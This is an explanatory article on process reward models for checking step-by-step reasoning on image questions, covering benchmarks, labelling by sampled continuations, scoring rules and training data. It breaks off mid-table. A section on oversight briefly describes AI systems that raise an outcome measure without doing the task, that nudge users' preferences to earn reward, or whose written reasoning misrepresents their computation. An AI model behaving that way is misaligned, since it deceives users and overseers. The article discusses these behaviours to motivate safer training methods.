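# Process reward models for multimodal reasoning, and their training on reweighted data domains

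## What is a process reward model?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution for correctness. Developers train PRMs to check the work of other models, mostly large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They use the scores to pick the best of several solutions to a problem, or as the reward when they train the solving model further. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in mathematics, programming, robotics and reasoning about images. When a problem includes an image, a PRM has to check both whether a step follows from the earlier ones and whether it fits what the image shows.

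Take a bar chart of a shop's umbrella sales, with a bar at 40 for April and a bar at 25 for May, and the question of how far sales in the two months differed. A vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text as input) might write:

1. The chart shows sales of 25 in April and 40 in May.
2. The difference is 40 − 25 = 15.
3. The answer is 15.

The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong. The model swapped the two bars, which didn't change the size of the difference between them. If the question had been whether sales rose or fell, the same misreading would have produced a wrong answer.

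Each numbered line is a reasoning step, a segment of the solution that a checker scores as a unit. The model that wrote the lines is the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, and its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) sets out the difference compactly. For a question q and a solution x made of steps x₁, x₂ and so on:

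- p = ORM(q, x) is the probability that the final answer in x is correct;
- pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ) is the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

For image questions, q includes the picture. In training, an ORM would receive the umbrella solution labeled "correct", as a flawless solution would be. A PRM would receive step 1 labeled "incorrect". Research groups have differed on how to label steps like step 2, where the subtraction is valid but starts from false numbers.

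### Choosing among several solutions

A policy model picks its words partly at random, so it can produce many different solutions to one question. Self-consistency, or majority voting, keeps the most common final answer and needs no trained verifier. Best-of-N takes N solutions and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. If the verifier is a PRM, it must first combine its step scores into one number, for example by averaging or multiplying them.

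Two reference figures help in judging these methods. Pass@1 is accuracy with a single sample, and pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N samples is right. Suppose a model answers five questions four times each:

| Question | Right answer | Four sampled answers | Most common answer | Answer the verifier scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15, 15, 12, 15 | 15 | 15 |
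| 2 | 8 | 6, 8, 6, 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7, 5, 7, 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 30 | 20, 20, 30, 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 10, 14, 10, 16 | 10 | 14 |

Seven of the twenty samples are right, so pass@1 is 35%. Self-consistency answers questions 1 and 3 correctly, which is 40%. Best-of-4 also gets question 2 right, which brings it to 60%. Pass@4 is 80%, because every question except 5 has at least one right answer among its samples.

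No selector could have scored above 80% here, because a selector chooses among finished solutions and none of those for question 5 was correct. Question 4 did have a correct solution, but the verifier did not choose it. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of N is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.25, this is 68% with four samples and 90% with eight. More samples raise the limit on a selector's accuracy, but they also add wrong solutions that the verifier may choose. The limit does not apply to methods that use step scores to guide generation, since those produce new solutions.

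In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) drew eight solutions per question from InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model. Average accuracy over seven image-reasoning benchmarks was 32.8% at pass@1 and 41.1% when they used their PRM to choose among the eight. An ORM trained on nearly the same data scored 1.5 points lower than the PRM. Self-consistency, which uses voting and no verifier, scored 2.4 points lower than the PRM, so voting alone gave about six of the PRM's eight points of improvement over pass@1.

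All of these measures count final answers only. The umbrella solution would pass as a success under every one of them.

### Origins in school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) presents the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured both final-answer error and trace error, which is the share of solutions with the right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Human raters read the solutions to identify wrong steps.

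One version of the model was trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. With majority voting over 96 samples, their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The first version correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

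Uesato and colleagues then added reward models. To train a PRM, they had annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and labelled that step and everything after it as incorrect. (By this convention, step 2 of the umbrella solution is incorrect too.) When the PRM chose among the imitator's solutions, trace error fell to 3.5% and final-answer error to 14.1%. The ORM did nearly as well, with 4.4% and 14.8%. The best system overall, with 3.4% trace error and 12.7% final-answer error, used an ORM in both training and selection. However, the trace figures are too noisy to rank the leading systems reliably. The 3.4% is an average across raters, and it ranges from 0 if both raters must see an error to 6.8% if one is enough.

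Although the ORM learned only from final answers, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to the right number. It may not hold for image questions, many of which are multiple-choice, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

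The reward models also helped identify which questions the system should leave unanswered. When it skipped the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error on the rest dropped from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Six months later, in May 2023, OpenAI published a much larger comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). The researchers built their reward models on GPT-4 and used MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems. They paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, they mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in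 each. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions therefore reach the right answer, so at most one in seven can have a right answer and a wrong step.

For the main test, Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and scored each solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities for its steps. The PRM's top-scoring solution was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from school examinations and competitions too recent to be in the models' training data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

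The two reward models had learned from different solutions, though, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the training solutions were identical and only the labels differed. The models trained on step labels did better at every data size. The large PRM supplied the labels in place of human judges, so the experiment is a fair test of the form of the feedback, but any systematic errors that PRM makes can carry over into the labels. To reconcile their findings with the 2022 result, they suggested that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that step labels have an advantage once there are enough of them.

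The two groups measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by final answer and did not report trace error. Their result shows that step labels can produce a better selector of correct answers, at least in mathematics, but it does not show how often the steps behind those answers were sound. They also published examples of errors that the PRM missed, including a probability solution that counted only half the favourable outcomes.

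Few groups can afford human labels in such numbers, and most later projects estimate them by sampling, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation.

### Why oversight researchers took an interest

Both teams had safety in mind as well as accuracy, and both cited *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought. They gave two reasons to judge systems by how they work. First, some of the most important tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, have no outcome available to train on. Second, where an outcome measure does exist, a capable enough system may learn to raise the measure without doing the task. If people approve each step because it makes sense in itself, the system has less opportunity to exploit the final measure.

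Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on overall user satisfaction, which could earn reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no reward for any later change it causes in their preferences.

Lightman and colleagues noted that safety methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax, and that companies under competitive pressure may refuse to use such methods as a result. In their experiments the tax was negative, because the method they considered safer also found more right answers. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

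There are good objections. A commenter on *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, pointed out that the experiments measured capability and were related to safety only by analogy. Another commenter, replying to the essay from Ought, doubted that process supervision would last, because whoever maintains a deployed system will feel strong pressure to optimise it for results. The most serious difficulty, which Uesato and colleagues point out, is that written reasoning need not match the computation that produced the answer. If it does not, a PRM may reward text that only looks like good reasoning.

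The oversight case is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that checking steps rewards sound reasoning and not only lucky answers. Benchmark accuracy cannot settle it. If it is true, then among solutions with the right final answer, those a PRM selects should contain fewer wrong steps than those an ORM or a majority vote selects. Trace error measures this, and in the 2022 experiment the PRM's advantage over the ORM on this measure was within the noise.

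### What images add

The first difficulty with images is that they add a second source of error. In a text problem, everything the checker needs is in the words. In the umbrella solution, step 1 reads well and the arithmetic after it is correct, so the checker can find the mistake only by comparing the step with the chart. A step like this, which misstates what the image shows rather than drawing a faulty inference, is a perception error.

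In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separated the perception steps in models' solutions from the reasoning steps and checked the perception steps against the image. They found that a model's final-answer accuracy did not correlate with how often its perception steps were false. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) gives examples from visual puzzles in which models chose the right option with a partly flawed explanation, but the examples don't show how often this happens.

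Wrong answers often involve a misreading of the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) attributes most errors by Vision-R1, a vision-language model trained to reason at length, to perception. The problem persists in more recent models. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), 42 of 44 annotated solutions with wrong answers contained a visual misinterpretation. The sample is small and covers one kind of task, and a solution with a misreading may also contain a bad inference. But a PRM that checked only the logic would miss an error in nearly all of these solutions.

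The other difficulty is the training data. Pictures vary far more than the wording of mathematics problems, so a PRM for images needs examples from many sources, such as charts, geometry, science diagrams and everyday photographs. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DreamPRM*, drew on 15 datasets and argue that the quality of such data is more uneven than that of text-only data. Some questions can be answered without their image, so they give a PRM no practice in checking words against a picture. Others are so easy that almost any solution succeeds, which leaves few wrong steps to learn from.

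When datasets are pooled without weighting, each example from a weak dataset affects training as much as one from a strong dataset. Cao and colleagues instead learned a weight for each dataset. The weights ranged from 0.55 for AI2D, a collection of questions about diagrams, to 1.49 for M3CoT, whose questions require several steps of reasoning over both text and images. Because these weights were learned during training, they reflect what helped one particular PRM and are not an independent rating of the datasets.

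## How does a vision-language model turn a reasoning step into a score?

A vision-language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An easy way to score a reasoning step is to train the model to judge the step with a one-token verdict, then use the probability of the favourable verdict as the score.

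### A chat with one-token replies

VisualPRM, the 8-billion-parameter PRM that Wang and colleagues published in March 2025, processes each solution as a chat. The first message contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later message contains only the next step, so the umbrella solution would take three messages. The model replies to each message with "+" for a correct step or "-" for an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues score the step by counting "+" as 1 and "-" as 0 and weighting each value by its probability, so the score equals the probability of "+".

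To score a solution, Wang and colleagues put a "+" placeholder in every reply slot, so the model doesn't have to write the replies, and run the whole chat through the model once (a forward pass). The model computes the probabilities at each position only from the text before it, so this single pass scores every step without later steps affecting earlier scores. But the placeholders stay in the text, so the model scores step 3 after two "+" replies even if it gave step 1 a very low score.

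Without special training, a vision-language model's step judgments are barely better than random choice for selecting solutions. Wang and colleagues prompted the general-purpose InternVL2.5-8B to judge steps, and used its judgments to choose among eight solutions per question. The chosen solutions were right 33.2% of the time, against 33.0% for random choices. The 78-billion-parameter version reached 34.2%, and VisualPRM reached 41.1%. The general-purpose models approved most steps, so most solutions got similar scores. They were also slow, because they wrote out their judgments token by token.

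Some recent PRMs still score each step in a single pass. Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, compute the score from the model's logits, the raw values that it converts into probabilities. If z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the two verdicts, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(z₊ − z₋))) = P(+) / (P(+) + P(−)).

Dividing by the sum means that any probability the model assigns to other tokens doesn't lower the score.

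Gui and colleagues also give examples of how editing a step changes VisualPRM's scores. In a problem about a triangle, they changed 20cos(60°) = 10 to 20cos(60°) = 11, and the step's score fell from 0.818 to 0.037. In another step, they called the side adjacent to a marked angle the opposite side. This edit also made the step false, but its score rose from 0.924 to 0.963.

For DreamPRM, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, as a classifier. It takes the image, the question and the first i steps of a solution, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for that partial solution, without using a verdict token.

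### What the scores estimate

Both groups labelled steps by Monte Carlo estimation instead of human judgement. A policy model completes the solution several times from step i, and mcᵢ is the share of these completions that reach the right answer. Cao and colleagues trained their classifier to predict mcᵢ by minimising the squared error. Wang and colleagues labelled a step "+" if mcᵢ was above zero, meaning that at least one of 16 completions reached the right answer.

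The same score therefore means different things in the two models. If half of the continuations from a step succeed, DreamPRM's target is 0.5, but VisualPRM's label is "+". Because only one of 16 continuations has to succeed, a step whose continuations each have a 5% chance of success still has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of being labelled "+". A score near 0.5 from VisualPRM therefore suggests that continuations from the step rarely succeed, while the same score from DreamPRM suggests that about half do. Wang and colleagues tried stricter cut-offs for "+", but these lowered accuracy slightly, from 41.1% with a cut-off of zero to 40.0% with a cut-off of 0.25.

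Scores of this kind are value-based. In reinforcement learning, the value of a position is the reward an agent can expect from then on. Similarly, a value-based PRM estimates whether the solution can still reach the right answer. *VisualPRM400K* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the VisualPRM paper, calls the output a "value score".

Wang and colleagues also trained an advantage-based version, which estimates whether a step improved the solution's chances. A step is labelled "+" if mcᵢ is higher than mcᵢ₋₁, "=" if it is about the same and "-" if it is lower. These labels count as 1, 0 and −1, so the step's score is P(+) − P(−). Suppose that 12 of 16 continuations succeed after step 1, 8 after step 2 and 8 after step 3. The value-based labels are "+" for all three steps, but the advantage-based labels are "-" for step 2 and "=" for step 3, which correctly identifies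 step 2 as the harmful step.

Advantage seems closer to what people mean by judging a step, since it separates the step's effect from the state of the solution before it. But it did worse as a selector, with an accuracy of 37.4% against 41.1% for the value-based version when both averaged their step scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. Suppose a step changes nothing, and the true chance of success is 75% both before and after it. With 16 independent continuations each time, the shares that succeed match exactly in only about 16% of cases. In the other 84%, chance alone produces a rise or a fall, and if any difference counts, the step is wrongly labeled "+" or "-". The value-based label would be wrong only if all 16 continuations failed, a probability of less than one in a billion.

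Sampling more continuations and counting only differences above a minimum size would reduce this noise. The result is therefore evidence against advantage-based scoring with labels estimated from few continuations, and it may not hold for less noisy labels. Neither approach would catch the misreading in the umbrella solution, because continuations that start from the swapped bars still reach 15.

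### Combining step scores

The rule that combines the step scores p₁, p₂, …, pₙ into one number can change which solution wins. Take three solutions with three steps each, where A scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), B scores (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and C scores (0.99, 0.6, 0.6):

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.730 | A |
| Minimum | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
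| Maximum | max(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 | C |
| Product | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.324 | 0.343 | 0.356 | C |
| Last step | pₙ | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
| Sum of log-odds | Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) | 3.99 | 2.54 | 5.41 | C |

Ranking by the mean step score puts A first, even though A contains the lowest-scoring step, because two good steps make up for it. Ranking by the minimum puts B first, because only the weakest step in each counts.

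DreamPRM sums the steps' log-odds. A step's odds are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The log-odds are zero at p = 0.5 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. In C, the step at 0.99 contributes 4.60 of the 5.41 total, and the two steps at 0.6 contribute 0.41 each. One very high score can therefore outweigh several mediocre ones. This can't happen with the product, because no factor can be greater than 1.

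A sum of log-odds also depends on the number of steps. Four steps at 0.8 add up to 5.5, while eight steps at 0.75 add up to 8.8, so the longer solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. The product of the scores has the opposite bias, giving 0.41 for the shorter solution and 0.10 for the longer one. Cao and colleagues prompt the policy model for a fixed five steps: restate the question, gather evidence from the image, identify any needed background knowledge, reason from the evidence, and conclude. As long as the model keeps to this format, every solution has the same number of terms. Dividing the sum by the number of steps would allow the rule to be used on solutions of varying length. *MM-PRM* (2025), which describes another PRM for multimodal mathematics, includes a related rule, the mean of the odds without the logarithm. This mean removes the effect of length but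 gives even more weight to high scores, since a step at 0.99 has odds of 99 and a step at 0.6 has odds of 1.5.

Wang and colleagues compared the mean, minimum and maximum for VisualPRM in their best-of-eight test on seven benchmarks, where InternVL2.5-8B's pass@1 was 32.8%:

| Training labels | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based, all steps | 41.1% | 40.4% | 35.9% |
| Value-based, up to the first wrong step | 40.6% | 40.3% | 37.0% |
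| Advantage-based | 37.4% | 36.8% | 36.9% |

The maximum does badly because most solutions open with a step that scores close to 1 and most errors come later, so the highest score is a poor indicator of whether the solution is sound. The mean does best, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its use of several scores, so that errors in single scores partly cancel out.

The gap between the mean and the minimum is only 0.7 points, and without error bars it is hard to know whether it is real. The choice may still matter, because a selector that uses the mean can prefer a solution with one bad step, as it did with A. The minimum is the more natural choice for a user who cares about sound reasoning as well as right answers, and it lowers accuracy only slightly in these results.

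Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest would make sense if each score were the probability that one step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which studies text-only mathematics, argues that a Monte Carlo score is instead a forecast of whether the solution will succeed from that point. Each forecast already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same evidence several times. The final step's score reflects the whole solution, and in the paper's tests it did significantly better than the product or the minimum for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

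*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024) had already found the same pattern. It trained a PRM on Monte Carlo shares and found that selecting solutions by their last step's score worked best. The paper notes that this in effect uses the PRM as an ORM. Because the PRM still beat a real ORM, the paper suggests that step labels may help mainly by improving what the model learns in training, and less by giving the selector separate scores to use. If so, a PRM's better accuracy is weak evidence that the selector is rejecting solutions because of particular bad steps.

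The log-odds rule also comes from this literature. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), which Cao and colleagues cite, compared ten rules and found that those based on odds or log-odds usually beat those based on probabilities. As a rule of thumb, it recommends giving high scores heavy weight when labels come from sampling. It suggests that the minimum worked well for Lightman and colleagues because their labels came from people looking for mistakes, and a single mistake is enough to spoil a solution.

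No rule wins consistently in other comparisons. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the same order as for VisualPRM, with the mean slightly ahead of the minimum and the maximum far behind, but adopted the minimum on the principle that one error invalidates a proof. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the last score only marginally better than the product, and concluded from earlier work that the effect of the rule depends on the PRM. VisualPRM's labels record whether any continuation succeeded, unlike the shares used in the 2024 experiment. The rules are worth testing again for any PRM trained on new labels.

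### Writing an analysis before scoring

In a single pass, the model can do little reasoning before it produces its one token, but a hard step may require it to find a detail in the image, redo a calculation and compare the results. Some developers therefore train PRMs to write an analysis before they give a score. Zheng and colleagues summarise this design as "think" and then "judge", and identify GM-PRM (2025) as the first multimodal PRM of this type. According to *PaLMR* (2026), GM-PRM can also revise the solutions it checks, so that best-of-N can choose from improved versions.

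*VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines a written analysis with token probabilities. The paper first appeared in August 2025 and was later revised to use a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. VRPRM receives the image, the question and the complete solution, and writes one analysis of the whole solution. It then outputs a single token, 1 or 0, for each step in order, and the probability of 1 is the step's score. The selector averages these scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, places such designs between models that only output a score and models that only write text.

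VRPRM differs from VisualPRM in two ways besides the analysis. First, its own earlier verdicts stay in the chat, where VisualPRM has "+" placeholders. Second, it receives the complete solution at the start, so its score for step 1 can depend on step 5. That may help it detect an early mistake from its consequences, but the method, as described, therefore can't score a half-finished solution to guide the next step.

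Training has two stages, and both use the Monte Carlo shares from VisualPRM's training data. Chen and colleagues labeled a step 0 if its share was at most 0.125 and 1 if it was at least 0.75, and they didn't train on the labels of steps in between. For the first stage, they had Kimi-K2.6, a model from Moonshot, write example analyses. Kimi received the image, question, reference answer and solution, and reasoned about them before judging every step. Chen and colleagues kept a response only if its judgments matched all the 0 and 1 labels, and then had Kimi condense its reasoning to at most 180 words. About two-thirds of the examples passed, but fewer than half of those containing a wrong step did. This left 1,378 chats with about 5,500 usable step labels. In training, errors on the labels counted four times as much per token as errors on the analysis.

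The second stage is reinforcement learning on 40,000 further examples, which have step labels but no written analyses. The model writes 16 evaluations for each example, and each evaluation is rewarded mostly for how well its verdicts match the labels. Bonuses for correct format and moderate length make up 8% of the reward. The model can therefore learn any way of analysing a solution that leads to the right verdicts.

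Chen and colleagues emphasise how few labels VRPRM needs, since VisualPRM learned from 400,000 examples. The gap is smaller than it looks. The 5,500 figure counts single steps, while the 40,000 figure counts whole solutions, which contain about 165,000 step labels. VRPRM also starts from a different base model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

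On VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions whose steps people have labelled, VRPRM scores 69.2 and VisualPRM scores 62.2, where random guessing gets 50. Without the written analysis, VRPRM scores 65.5, so the analysis appears to add about four points, and training and the choice of base model account for the rest of its lead over VisualPRM. Those four points may not come from the analysis alone, because the version without it also returns all its verdicts in one list instead of answering step by step, and this change of format could affect the score.

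The gains in selecting answers are much larger. With eight solutions per question and six benchmarks, average accuracy was:

| Policy model | One solution | Chosen by VisualPRM | Chosen by VRPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.9% | 43.0% | 58.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 40.6% | 47.0% | 64.0% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.9% | 52.7% | 72.0% |

For the smallest policy model this is a relative improvement of 59%, the largest of the three. (*PaLMR* credits VRPRM with a relative improvement of over 100%, a figure that doesn't match the current version of the paper.)

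A seven-point lead at judging steps seems too small to explain a lead of 16 to 19 points at choosing answers. VRPRM may partly solve the problems itself. Its base model is newer than the InternVL2.5 models and trained to reason at length, and a critic that works out the answer in its analysis can simply favour solutions that agree with it. That would be useful in practice, but it would have little to do with checking steps. Comparing these results with the critic's own answers to the questions would help to show how much of the lead comes from solving problems rather than checking steps. The training prompts also include the reference answer, which Chen and colleagues state the model is not given in evaluation, so VRPRM has to check solutions under harder conditions than those it trained on. Gains this large under those conditions need to be replicated by another group.

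The analysis also takes time. VRPRM took 2.1 seconds and 242 output tokens per solution, compared with 0.4 seconds and about 10 tokens for VisualPRM on the same hardware. Without the analysis, VRPRM took 0.55 seconds. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a developer could use the same computing power to generate more candidate solutions and check them with a verifier that needs less computation. With VisualPRM, though, going from 8 to 128 solutions per question raised InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy only modestly, from 41.2% to 44.0%. If VRPRM's gains hold up, a slower but better critic would be the better use of the computing power, at least for these policy models.

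Better training can also make up some of the difference without a written analysis. RelPRM, which scores each step in one pass, reached 66.2 on VisualProcessBench in November 2026 after Gui and colleagues trained it on step labels that a program had checked against the image. Another approach makes the visual claims explicit. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), the policy model states which visual fact each step relies on, a separate model extracts facts from the image, and the system lowers the scores of image-dependent steps when the stated and extracted facts don't match.

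## How are steps labelled by Monte Carlo estimation, and how far can the labels be trusted?

A PRM needs a label for every step in its training data, but most question sets supply only a final answer. Monte Carlo estimation labels step i by sampling K continuations from it and computing mcᵢ, the share that reach the known answer. Cao and colleagues used mcᵢ itself as a soft label for DreamPRM. VisualPRM was trained on hard labels, which are 1 if mcᵢ > 0 and 0 otherwise.

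Suppose a question about the umbrella chart asks for total sales over the two months, which is 65, and a model writes:

1. The chart shows sales of 40 in April and 25 in May.
2. The total is 40 + 25 = 55.
3. The answer is 55.

With K = 4, the developer might see these results:

| Cut after | Answers of the four continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 65, 65, 55, 65 | 0.75 | 1 |
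| Step 2 | 55, 55, 65, 55 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 55, 55, 55, 55 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 is true, but its soft label is only 0.75 because one continuation made a later mistake. Step 2 is false, but its hard label is "correct" because one continuation redid the sum.

### Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM

The method comes from text-only mathematics. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step in *Math-Shepherd* as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program values a position by playing on from it many times. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH, they sampled 15 solutions from each of two models, then had a third model, LLemma-7B, write eight continuations from each step. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions without human annotation. They trained on hard labels mainly for convenience, since a language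 model can learn two verdict tokens without changes to its design.

Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, a Google paper from June 2024, describes a procedure named OmegaPRM that takes less. It follows a suggestion by Lightman and colleagues that a PRM needs labels only up to the first wrong step. OmegaPRM finds that step by binary search, halving the range of candidate steps each time.

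A program can use binary search to find the first error in an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer. It first samples continuations after step 4. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the program treats steps 1 to 4 as sound and samples again after step 6. If one of those succeeds too, it samples after step 7. If none of the continuations from there succeed, it labels step 7 as the first error. This takes three rounds of sampling, while checking each possible position in turn could take seven. With 16 continuations per round, that is 48 continuations instead of up to 112. With M steps and k continuations per round, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM.

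The search is reliable only if no label is wrong. Suppose the error is in step 2, but one continuation from step 4 happens to reach the right answer. The program then searches only the second half for the error and labels steps 1 to 4 as correct.

OmegaPRM also reuses its continuations. Those that end in a wrong answer become new solutions to search, and because many of them share their opening steps, they form a tree. The program gives each continuation a priority of

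α^(1 − mc) × β^(length / L),

where mc is the success share at the point where the continuation starts, α and β are constants between 0 and 1, and L is a reference length. A short continuation that went wrong from a promising position therefore ranks highest. The reasoning is that the model should have been able to avoid such a mistake, so a PRM that learns to spot it will be useful. A second term favours starting points that the program has rarely visited. The search skips points from which every continuation succeeds or every one fails. In this way the Google researchers collected more than 1.5 million step labels.

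*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) refines the search by choosing the starting point based on the question's difficulty. In the paper's example, this finds a mistake in the third step after two rounds instead of three.

### Building VisualPRM400K

Wang and colleagues applied the method to images to build VisualPRM400K, the training set for VisualPRM. They took questions from MMPR v1.1, an existing collection that covers everyday photographs, science, charts, mathematics, documents and text in images, and used InternVL2.5 models to generate four solutions to each question. To limit computation, they merged steps in long solutions so that no solution had more than 12 steps. The average was 5.6.

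They sampled 16 continuations from every step of every solution rather than using binary search. The set has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, which implies roughly 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps have the hard label "incorrect".

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also paid people to label 26,950 steps for their test set, VisualProcessBench, which took 39 person-days at about 37 dollars a day. At that rate, labelling 2 million steps by hand would take about 2,900 person-days and cost about 107,000 dollars, a large sum for a university group but not for a major AI company. Sampling therefore makes the most sense for groups with spare computing power and little money for annotators, and for questions that only experts could check.

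A PRM learns little about distinguishing good steps from bad ones when questions are very easy or very hard, whichever kind of label it is trained on. Every step is labelled 1 if the model completing the solution always reaches the correct answer, even after a mistake, and 0 if it never does, even when the step only restates the question.

### How precise is a label from 16 continuations?

Each continuation either reaches the answer or doesn't, so a soft label behaves like the share of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of the label is

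√(p(1 − p) / K).

For a step with success probability p = 0.5 and K = 16 continuations, the standard error of the label is 0.125. Two such steps could easily get labels of 0.375 and 0.625. Halving the error would take 64 continuations per step, or about 128 million for a dataset the size of VisualPRM400K.

A hard label is "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which rises quickly with K:

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
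|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The 25% row matters most for image questions, because many of them offer four options. If the model guesses at random in every continuation from a step, that step still has a 99% chance of being labelled "correct". Its soft label would average 0.25, which at least separates it from steps that reliably lead to the answer.

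Sampling more continuations makes a soft label more precise, but it also makes a step more likely to get the hard label "correct". With enough continuations, a step gets the hard label "incorrect" only if no continuation from that step can succeed.

The two kinds of error also affect training differently. A PRM trained on soft labels tends to predict the average label of steps it cannot distinguish, so with enough data the random errors largely cancel out. With hard labels, the average is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Given 16 continuations, a PRM should learn to score a step followed by blind guessing at about 0.99, and more training data would bring the score closer to that figure rather than to p.

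The rule that Chen and colleagues used for VRPRM, which ignores steps with shares between 0.125 and 0.75, handles guessing better. If a step is followed by blind guessing among four options, the rule almost never labels it correct, labels it incorrect about 20% of the time, and otherwise ignores it. However, this leaves many steps with no training signal.

### What the labels measure

Even a perfectly precise label would measure how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, not whether the step is correct. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness depends on the step and shouldn't change with the model that finishes the solution. A sampled label does change with that model, and it can mark a correct step as wrong or a wrong step as correct.

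A false step gets a high label if the continuations recover from it. In the sales example, one continuation noticed that 40 + 25 is not 55. Models trained to reason at length often recheck their work, so a better completing model can label false steps less accurately. Continuations can also guess the right answer, as in the four-option case above. And some errors, like the swapped bars in the first umbrella solution, don't affect the answer. Sampling more continuations would only make the high label for such an error look more certain.

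A sound step gets a low label if the model fails later for other reasons. Suppose a model has only a 2% chance of solving a hard geometry question, even after a flawless first step. There is a 72% chance that all 16 continuations will fail, in which case the step will be labelled "incorrect". If a vision-language model consistently misreads one detail of an image, sound steps written before it uses that detail could get low labels in the same way.

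One of the examples that Wang and colleagues print from VisualPRM400K shows how fragile the labels can be. The image is a typed letter that mentions the date 11/20, and the question asks for the date in the document. The solution and its soft labels run as follows:

| Step | Content | mc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Announces that it will find the date | 0.0625 |
| 1 | Plans to look for a date in the text | 0.1875 |
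| 2 | Contains only a heading | 0.125 |
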